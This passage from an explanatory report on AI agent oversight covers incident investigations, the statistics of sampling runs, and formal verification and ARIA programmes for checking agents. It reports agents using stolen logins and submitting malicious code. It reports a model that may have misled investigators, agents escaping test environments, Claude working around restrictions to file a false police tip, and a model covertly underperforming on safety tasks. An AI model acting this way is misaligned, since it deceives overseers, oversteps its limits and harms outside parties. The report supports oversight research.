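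GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them deliberately. They thought a person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but they did not have time to read everything themselves.

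OpenAI also restricted the investigation:

- **Dates:** The investigators could examine 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and their later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems.
- **Questions:** They agreed on seven questions, none of them about whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.
- **Experiments:** They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved with different instructions.
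- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove non-public information, and limited direct quotations from the reasoning text to 30.

The investigators took no payment. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to the narrow scope of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* and to its use of a model involved in the incident. One argued that the investigation should not be called independent, since OpenAI controlled access and could edit the text. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to see more data. The published report includes the falsified records, so OpenAI evidently did not remove everything inconvenient. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions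 except where they note it, but they could not assess events outside their scope.

One critic wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate accidents without an invitation from the company involved. According to The Decoder, METR makes the more modest proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work.

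### Anthropic's search for unintended actions

Anthropic searched far more records, scanning 481 million transcripts in the review that The Next Web describes, and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests. At five minutes per transcript, 20,000 people would need about a year to read them all, so software has to do most of the reading. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would leave people with about 481,000 transcripts to check.

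A scan also tends to find only what its designers chose to look for. In a follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations for models breaking out of their test environments and for environments that were set up wrongly. In evaluations that used its own containment tools, it found no model breaking through them to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find setup errors that models had used.

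On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A model with web access can fill in a public form without breaking out of anything, so a search for escapes could easily miss such an action.

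Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both 2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The two months include detection and reporting, so they don't show how long Anthropic knew about the tip before telling the police. The distinction hardly matters to the police, because a false tip can waste detectives' time until they learn where it came from. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

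### Coverage, delay, reversibility and independence

| | AISI's cyber tests | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's October review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All 122 runs, through automated scanning and expert analysis | A bit over 90% of activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July | Evaluations and internal use |
| Detection delay | Up to about three days | Nine days from the first entry into Hugging Face's servers | About two months for the police tip, including reporting |
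| Reversibility | AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left on GitHub, but nobody can unsend a message | The companies replaced login details and rebuilt systems, but the agents had already copied private data | The tip ended up marked as spam; any time spent on it is lost |
| Independence | AISI investigated its own test and planned a METR review | Outside researchers, within limits set by OpenAI | Anthropic investigated its own models |

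The delays in the table are not directly comparable because they end at different events. AISI's ends with an alert, OpenAI's with the company identifying its own agents, and Anthropic's with a report to the people affected. The table also excludes any incidents that nobody has discovered, so typical delays may be longer than these cases suggest.

In the first two cases, people outside the organisation running the agents limited the damage before that organisation knew of the problem. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and Hugging Face shut the intruders out. Both had to spend time defending themselves against tests they hadn't agreed to.

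### How many runs a reviewer has to read

Reviewers who can't read everything could take a random sample. AISI's totals show how much that might miss. Suppose a reviewer had read 12 of the 122 runs, about a tenth, and 112 of the 122 were clean. The first run she picks is clean with probability 112/122, the second with probability 111/121 if the first was, and so on for 12 runs:

(112/122) × (111/121) × … × (101/111) ≈ 0.34

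She would therefore miss all 10 affected runs about 34% of the time, even if she recognised every bad action she reviewed. The last column shows her chance of missing a particular run, such as the one with the malicious pull request.

| Runs read at random | Chance of missing all 10 affected runs | Chance of missing one particular run |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 34% | 90% |
| 31 | 5% | 75% |
| 61 | 0.07% | 50% |

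An investigator who read a random half of the runs would almost certainly find that something was wrong, but would still have an even chance of missing the worst case. Random sampling is better for estimating how common a problem is than for finding a rare, serious instance.

She could improve her chances by reading only runs of the model that seems riskiest. Nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 were affected. If she read 12 of those 43 at random, her chance of missing all nine would be under 4%. But she would have to suspect the right model beforehand, and she would still miss the affected run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

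If a sample contains no bad runs, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on how common they could be. If a share p of all runs is bad, the chance that n independent random runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean reviews, the 95% upper limit is about 3%, so if a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a year, as many as 300 could still be bad. Lowering the limit to one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean reviews.

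The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run. If they catch only a share d of them, the upper limit rises to about 3/(dn). At the 54% detection rate from the last Magentic-UI study, the upper limit after 100 apparently clean reviews would be about 5.6%.

It also assumes that the runs are independent, but some of AISI's were not. One agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. A clean sample from before that point would have been weak evidence about the runs that followed.

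Some behaviour can't be detected by reading a single run, however carefully, and shows up only when groups of runs are compared. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that the company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when matched coding tasks were framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research.

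## Checking actions against a specification or independent evidence

An overseer can verify an agent's actions without watching the agent or reading its trace. They can check the result, for example by looking at the company's bank account to see whether the agent paid a supplier. They can also prove that an action or program meets a formal specification, or let separate parties check one another's claims.

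### Checking the result in the world

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research on agents up to 31 August 2026. It calls an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can show whether the work succeeded, whether it followed the rules and what important side effects it had. The evidence available depends on where the agent acts.

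| Setting | Typical evidence of success | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools in a test environment | The data returned, the final state of the system | Whether a valid command was what the user wanted |
| Live websites and desktop programs | The state of the account, a receipt, a separate query | Effects on other people or accounts |
| Work passed to another agent or a person | A signed result, a task record, a package of evidence | Whether "completed" is true, and whether the work was lawful |
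| Simulated worlds | Recorded states, episodes that researchers can repeat | Whether the agent learned the task or exploited a flaw in the simulator |
| Robots and laboratories | Independent sensors, calibrated measurements, physical inspection | Wear, contamination, or people in the way |

Suppose the mail-order company has a second agent, which pays suppliers. The agent reports that it has paid a £480 invoice from Harbour Packaging. The bank's records show whether £480 left the account, and a receipt from Harbour shows whether it arrived. To find out whether the company owed the money, someone has to match the invoice with an order and a delivery note. Software can do most of this matching, but it should get each document from its source, because a receipt saved by the agent does very little to confirm the agent's own report.

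Zhu and Cai warn that an agent can change the thing a check examines, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look right. For example, a web page may show the expected message even though the agent changed the wrong account. They recommend settling as much as possible before the agent acts, including the goal, the account or device involved, and the source of the measurements. Here the company might decide in advance to query the bank directly for the invoice number, the amount and the recipient's account.

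Checks on results can also reveal unreliable agents. τ-bench tests agents in simulated shops and airlines and scores them by whether the final state of the database complies with the rules for the task. Agents succeeded much less consistently over repeated attempts than their results on single attempts suggested. If errors are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8). One good result is therefore a poor reason to skip the next check.

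Software development is one of the easier fields for this kind of checking. Version control shows which lines an agent changed, tests run automatically, and developers can often undo a bad change. But tests cover only part of what a program should do, and if the agent wrote them, they may reflect its mistaken assumptions. Other goals, such as treating a customer fairly, can't be checked with a simple test like a database query, so Zhu and Cai would combine automatic checks with human judgement on whatever remains ambiguous.

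They conclude that the evidence for agents' growing ability to act is more convincing than the evidence that anyone can verify what agents do. Because they chose representative studies and didn't search systematically, this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement of the field. Even with better evidence, a check on results can find a wrong payment only after the money has gone.

### Proving that a payment follows a rule

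Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification can work before an action takes effect if the agent has to act through a verified program.

Suppose the company puts a small program between its agent and the bank. It sets a spending limit of £500 per payment and makes a list A of approved recipients. For a payment of a pounds to recipient r, the rule is:

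Allow the payment if and only if 0 < a ≤ 500 and r is in A.

| Payment the agent requests | Within the limit? | Recipient on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £480 to Harbour Packaging | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| £620 to Harbour Packaging | No | Yes | Refused |
| £90 to an unknown company | Yes | No | Refused |

The program contains only one command that sends money, and a request reaches it only after passing two checks. The first stops any request for more than £500, or for zero or less, and the second stops any request for an unlisted recipient. Every payment the program sends therefore follows the rule, even if an attacker has taken over the agent.

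Suppose Harbour Packaging accidentally emails the £480 invoice twice, and the agent pays it twice. The second payment is within the limit and goes to an approved recipient, so the program allows it. The proof is still correct, but the specification didn't require the invoice to be unpaid, so the company has paid £480 it didn't owe. The agent could also get round the limit by paying a £4,800 bill in ten parts.

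The company can add two conditions. The invoice must be unpaid, and the day's total T must not exceed £1,000 after the payment, so T + a ≤ 1,000. Whether the program allows a payment now depends on earlier ones, and the proof has to cover every possible sequence of payments. For the daily total, it needs only two steps:

1. At the start of the day, T = 0, so the total is within the limit.
2. If T is within the limit before a payment, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the program refuses any payment that would take it above £1,000.

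The total therefore stays within the limit however many payments the agent requests. This assumes that the program handles one payment at a time. If it handled two at once, each might pass the check before the other had been added to T. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Finding an invariant for a large program can take experts a long time, but checking one is usually much easier. Formal verification is a promising use for AI because a small, trusted program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI model that found it.

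AI is less helpful for deciding what the rule should be. Zhu and Cai give the example of the instruction "handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, acceptable airports, or whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. They propose turning such instructions into permissions that software can enforce. These permissions would name the resources and permitted operations, limit value and time, and set conditions for renewal or approval, but someone would still have to notice which conditions are missing.

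### Safeguarded AI

The UK research agency ARIA is trying to extend formal verification to much larger systems through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. It would combine a scientific model of the world with mathematical proofs. ARIA hoped this would lead to quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA (2025) reported that the programme was backed by £59 million.

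Programme director Nora Ammann set out a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled a separate area for machine learning and moved the £18 million earmarked for it into modelling and verification tools. Second, international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

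Ammann argues that people can't verify software as fast as AI agents now write it. One of her examples is a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The programme aims to have AI agents produce proofs along with the software, so that verification can keep up.

There are now two technical areas, tooling and applications. The table splits tooling into its four parts and applies each area to the payment agent.

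| Area | What ARIA wants to develop | What it could mean for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | A common mathematical language for systems that mix software, chance and physical processes | One model covers the program, late deliveries and errors in reading invoices |
| Tooling: infrastructure | Databases and proof checkers that many AI agents can use at once | Agents search for a proof in parallel, and the database accepts only proofs that pass the checker |
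| Tooling: human-AI interaction | Ways for people to write, question and review specifications | Software shows the manager that her rule would allow the same invoice twice |
| Tooling: sociotechnical integration | Fair ways to choose specifications, and institutions that can hold users to account | Suppliers have a say in how the company handles disputed invoices |
| Applications | Demonstrations in fields such as cybersecurity, energy and medical devices | A business uses the verified program for real payments |

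The theory has to cover systems whose behaviour is much harder to predict than a payment program's. Researchers may not be able to write a conventional proof for a neural network that controls part of a power grid. Ammann proposes training a second neural network to serve as a certificate, a mathematical object that proves the property if it passes a check. A simple kind of certificate assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number can never rise as the system runs, and every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the system can't reach a dangerous state. An AI model does the difficult search for the certificate, and a smaller, trusted program checks it.

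The strongest results Ammann cites are older than the programme. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, researchers put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. One component was seL4, the verified core of an operating system. The components held up under sustained attacks by professional testers. These results show that formal verification can protect real systems, but the work needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system. The programme is meant to find out whether AI can reduce that work enough.

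The revised plan contains goals but no new experimental results. Guarantees for a whole energy grid, or for the work of a large fleet of agents, remain aims. In May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tooling but still had some to allocate for applications. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann would consider it a success if by then it had produced a set of credible demonstrations and the toolkit that made them possible. She expects the most important applications to come later, from other people.

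### A business process with known error rates

One application project addresses a problem close to the mail-order company's. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes a project led by computer scientists Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker on AI systems that carry out or analyse business processes. It was one of nine UK projects in the applications area of the original plan. The team planned to build probabilistic models of the processes, analyse those models with PRISM, a set of verification tools, and then work with companies to apply the method.

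A small invented example shows the kind of guarantee this could give. An agent reads an invoice and prepares a payment, and it misreads 2% of invoices. A software check catches 90% of the misread ones and returns them to the agent, which starts again. Assume that the check never rejects a correct payment and that each attempt is independent. Let x be the probability that the company eventually makes a wrong payment. Either the check misses a misread invoice the first time, or it catches the error and the process begins again with the same probability x:

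x = 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × x

This gives x ≈ 0.0020, or about one wrong payment in 490 invoices. If the specification allows at most 0.3%, the process meets it. PRISM can calculate such probabilities for processes with far too many steps and branches to work through by hand.

However, the guarantee depends on the numbers in the model. If a supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the agent starts to misread 5%, x rises to about 0.0052 and the process no longer meets the specification. The original calculation was correct only for the earlier error rate. The company would have to keep measuring that rate by checking a sample of real payments against independent evidence.

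When the university announced the Oxford team's work in April 2025, it promised "quantitative guarantees" and benchmarks for AI-based business systems. The work was just starting, and the announcement included no error rates or verified processes.

### Agents that check one another's claims

When the payment agent deals with an agent at Harbour Packaging, neither company controls the other's software or can read its logs. The mail-order company wants evidence that Harbour has sent the boxes, and Harbour wants evidence that the money is on its way.

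Financial stakes can encourage the checking of agents' work. In *Horus*, Shi and Joo (2025) propose a protocol in which agents compete for tasks and the winner puts up money as a guarantee of its work. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can also put up money to trigger a formal check. The idea is that errors become rare if exposing one costs less than making one.

Suppose a challenger pays a £5 fee, then gains £100 if the result is wrong and loses £100 if it is right. If the probability that the result is wrong is q, the expected gain in pounds is 100q − 100(1 − q) − 5, which is positive only if q is above 52.5%. A challenger who thinks there is a 30% chance of an error would therefore not challenge the result, although that may be far too much risk for the customer. A larger reward would lower the threshold. The method also depends on evidence that a challenger can obtain. An outsider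 can rerun a calculation but can't easily find out whether a parcel left a private warehouse.

Some agents already have to judge people's claims. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can post a paid task, choose an applicant, inspect the evidence the person submits and release the payment. One study traced 99 of 303 tasks on the site to automated channels. Some tasks there involved identity fraud or getting round login checks. Evidence such as a photograph may prove that a person did the task without showing that the task was lawful.

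### Scaling Trust

ARIA's second programme is about agents that deal with one another on behalf of different people. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes three tracks:

- **Arena:** open competitions to test whether agents can work together securely
- **Tooling:** open-source agents and components that anyone can use, in the Arena or elsewhere
- **Fundamental research:** theory that could replace some test results with proofs, and new ways to establish trust in physical objects and events

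ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) gives a budget of £49.8 million. It offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for tooling and research, including three research centres. Both tracks are still open, and applications are reviewed quarterly.

ARIA's *Programme Thesis Scaling Trust* (2026) divides an agent's work into four tasks. The agent turns its user's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiates a shared policy with the other party, chooses or designs a protocol that satisfies the shared policy, and gives the user a report she can inspect and verify. The report is the most useful part for human oversight, but ARIA expected to focus mostly on the negotiation and the protocol.

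Cryptography and secure hardware could each let one side check a claim without seeing all the data behind it. With suitable cryptography, a patient could prove a fact about her health record to a researcher while keeping the record private. Secure hardware can do something similar by running a program inside a protected part of a chip. ARIA considers the hardware practical today, though with weaker guarantees, while the cryptography is still too slow or expensive for many uses.

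Claims about physical actions are harder to check. One challenge ARIA has considered is an "unforgeable physical receipt", a cryptographic proof that a robot performed the action it reported. Like the signature on a log entry, a sensor's signature can show that nobody has changed a measurement since it was signed, but not that the sensor was pointing at the right object. The research track therefore includes physical security measures, such as materials that are extremely difficult to copy.

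ARIA has also funded short exploratory projects. In one, described in Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, researchers studied whether AI agents that don't trust each other can negotiate contracts and keep to them. Another was a review of ways to make supply-chain data cryptographically verifiable.

### What the Arena would score

The Arena has not opened yet. ARIA planned to launch it in 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* competition page now gives early 2027. It will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others, known as red teams, will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses.

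The plans from early 2026 distinguish benchmarks, which test one agent by itself, from challenges, in which several agents interact live. In a challenge, each agent gets a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on revealing certain data. It then receives two main scores:

- **Utility:** how well it completes its task
- **Security:** how well it keeps to its policies

In its *Request for Proposal* (2026), ARIA explains that it wants to plot security and task completion on the same graph because an agent that never communicates can't leak information, so it would get a perfect security score without completing anything. ARIA also planned to measure cost and performance across different challenges. Red teams would score only by making other agents break their policies. These details may have changed, because ARIA expected to refine the scoring with its partners and the contestants.

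In one proposed challenge, two agents earn points for finding the entries that appear on both their private lists, and lose points if either learns anything else. If the mail-order company and Harbour both had lists of suspected fraudsters, their agents could compare them this way without revealing the other names. The task is easy to score because the organisers know both lists and can work out the correct answer. It will be harder to decide whether an agent broke a policy while running a business for weeks.

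The prizes are large enough to attract serious attempts to break the agents. ARIA's call set an initial prize pool of £8 million, with £250,000 a quarter for the active challenges and £1 million for each season. Contestants might also attack the Arena itself, for example by escaping their test environments or stealing other teams' code, so ARIA asked its partner to plan for this and intended to set up an independent safety committee. In July, an escape of this kind by OpenAI's agents reached outside companies.

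A good score would be evidence that an agent can protect its user's interests against determined opponents, but not that the user could tell when the agent had failed. One of ARIA's criteria for success is that people can use the tools without regular intervention, so the competitions mainly test agents, not human supervisors.

The programme could also make agents harder to oversee. ARIA acknowledges that agents that know cryptography might collude against people. Its list of things agents may do better than people or ordinary software includes hiding the true nature of an interaction from oversight. Zhu and Cai point out that agents with the same training data, tools or sources can make the same mistakes, so agents with different owners are not necessarily independent. If both companies' agents use the same model and misread the same delivery note, their agreement adds little evidence.

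### What people still have to decide

The main argument for these methods is that they don't depend on a person's attention. In the earlier example, a reviewer would have needed more than 11 hours a day to answer 2,000 requests. A program could check 2,000 payments in seconds and would apply the rule the same way to the last payment as to the first. It can also block a payment before any money moves. Ammann hopes such guarantees will let AI work in fields where people now have to supervise every step, and work faster and on larger systems than a human team could.

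People still have to choose the specification. Thinking hard about one rule is probably a better use of a manager's time than answering 200 requests a day, but a mistake in the rule can affect every payment instead of just one. Ammann accepts that as proofs take over more of the checking, more trust rests on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. ARIA wants tools that help with this by showing hidden assumptions and unusual cases that a rule permits.

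How well people would notice requirements missing from a specification is an open question. Even AI monitors missed many of the requirements that researchers had deleted in the AgentMonBench tests. A similar test for people could remove one condition from a payment rule and count how many managers notice, with and without a list of strange payments that the altered rule would allow.

People also have to trust the model of the world behind a proof. Suppose a fraudster tricks a clerk into changing the bank account number stored for Harbour Packaging. The agent then pays a genuine, unpaid invoice. The amount is within both limits and the recipient's name is on the list, but the money goes to the fraudster. The proof assumed that each name in the database was linked to the right account. Adding account numbers to the specification helps only if someone confirms them with the supplier.

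Other events fall outside the model. The agent might buy something on a website with a company card, so that the payment never reaches the verified program. Or the warehouse might flood, and the company might urgently need a £900 pump from a shop that isn't on the list. The program would refuse the payment, as the rule requires, and a person would have to decide whether to make an exception.

ARIA plans to handle some of these cases with monitoring software that compares new observations with the model during use and flags those that don't fit. In physical systems, a simpler backup controller could take over. These measures can limit the damage, but detecting something unexpected often isn't enough to determine what the company would want done about it. A person would then have fewer cases to review than with today's approval requests, but they would probably be harder, and she would have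 less recent practice.
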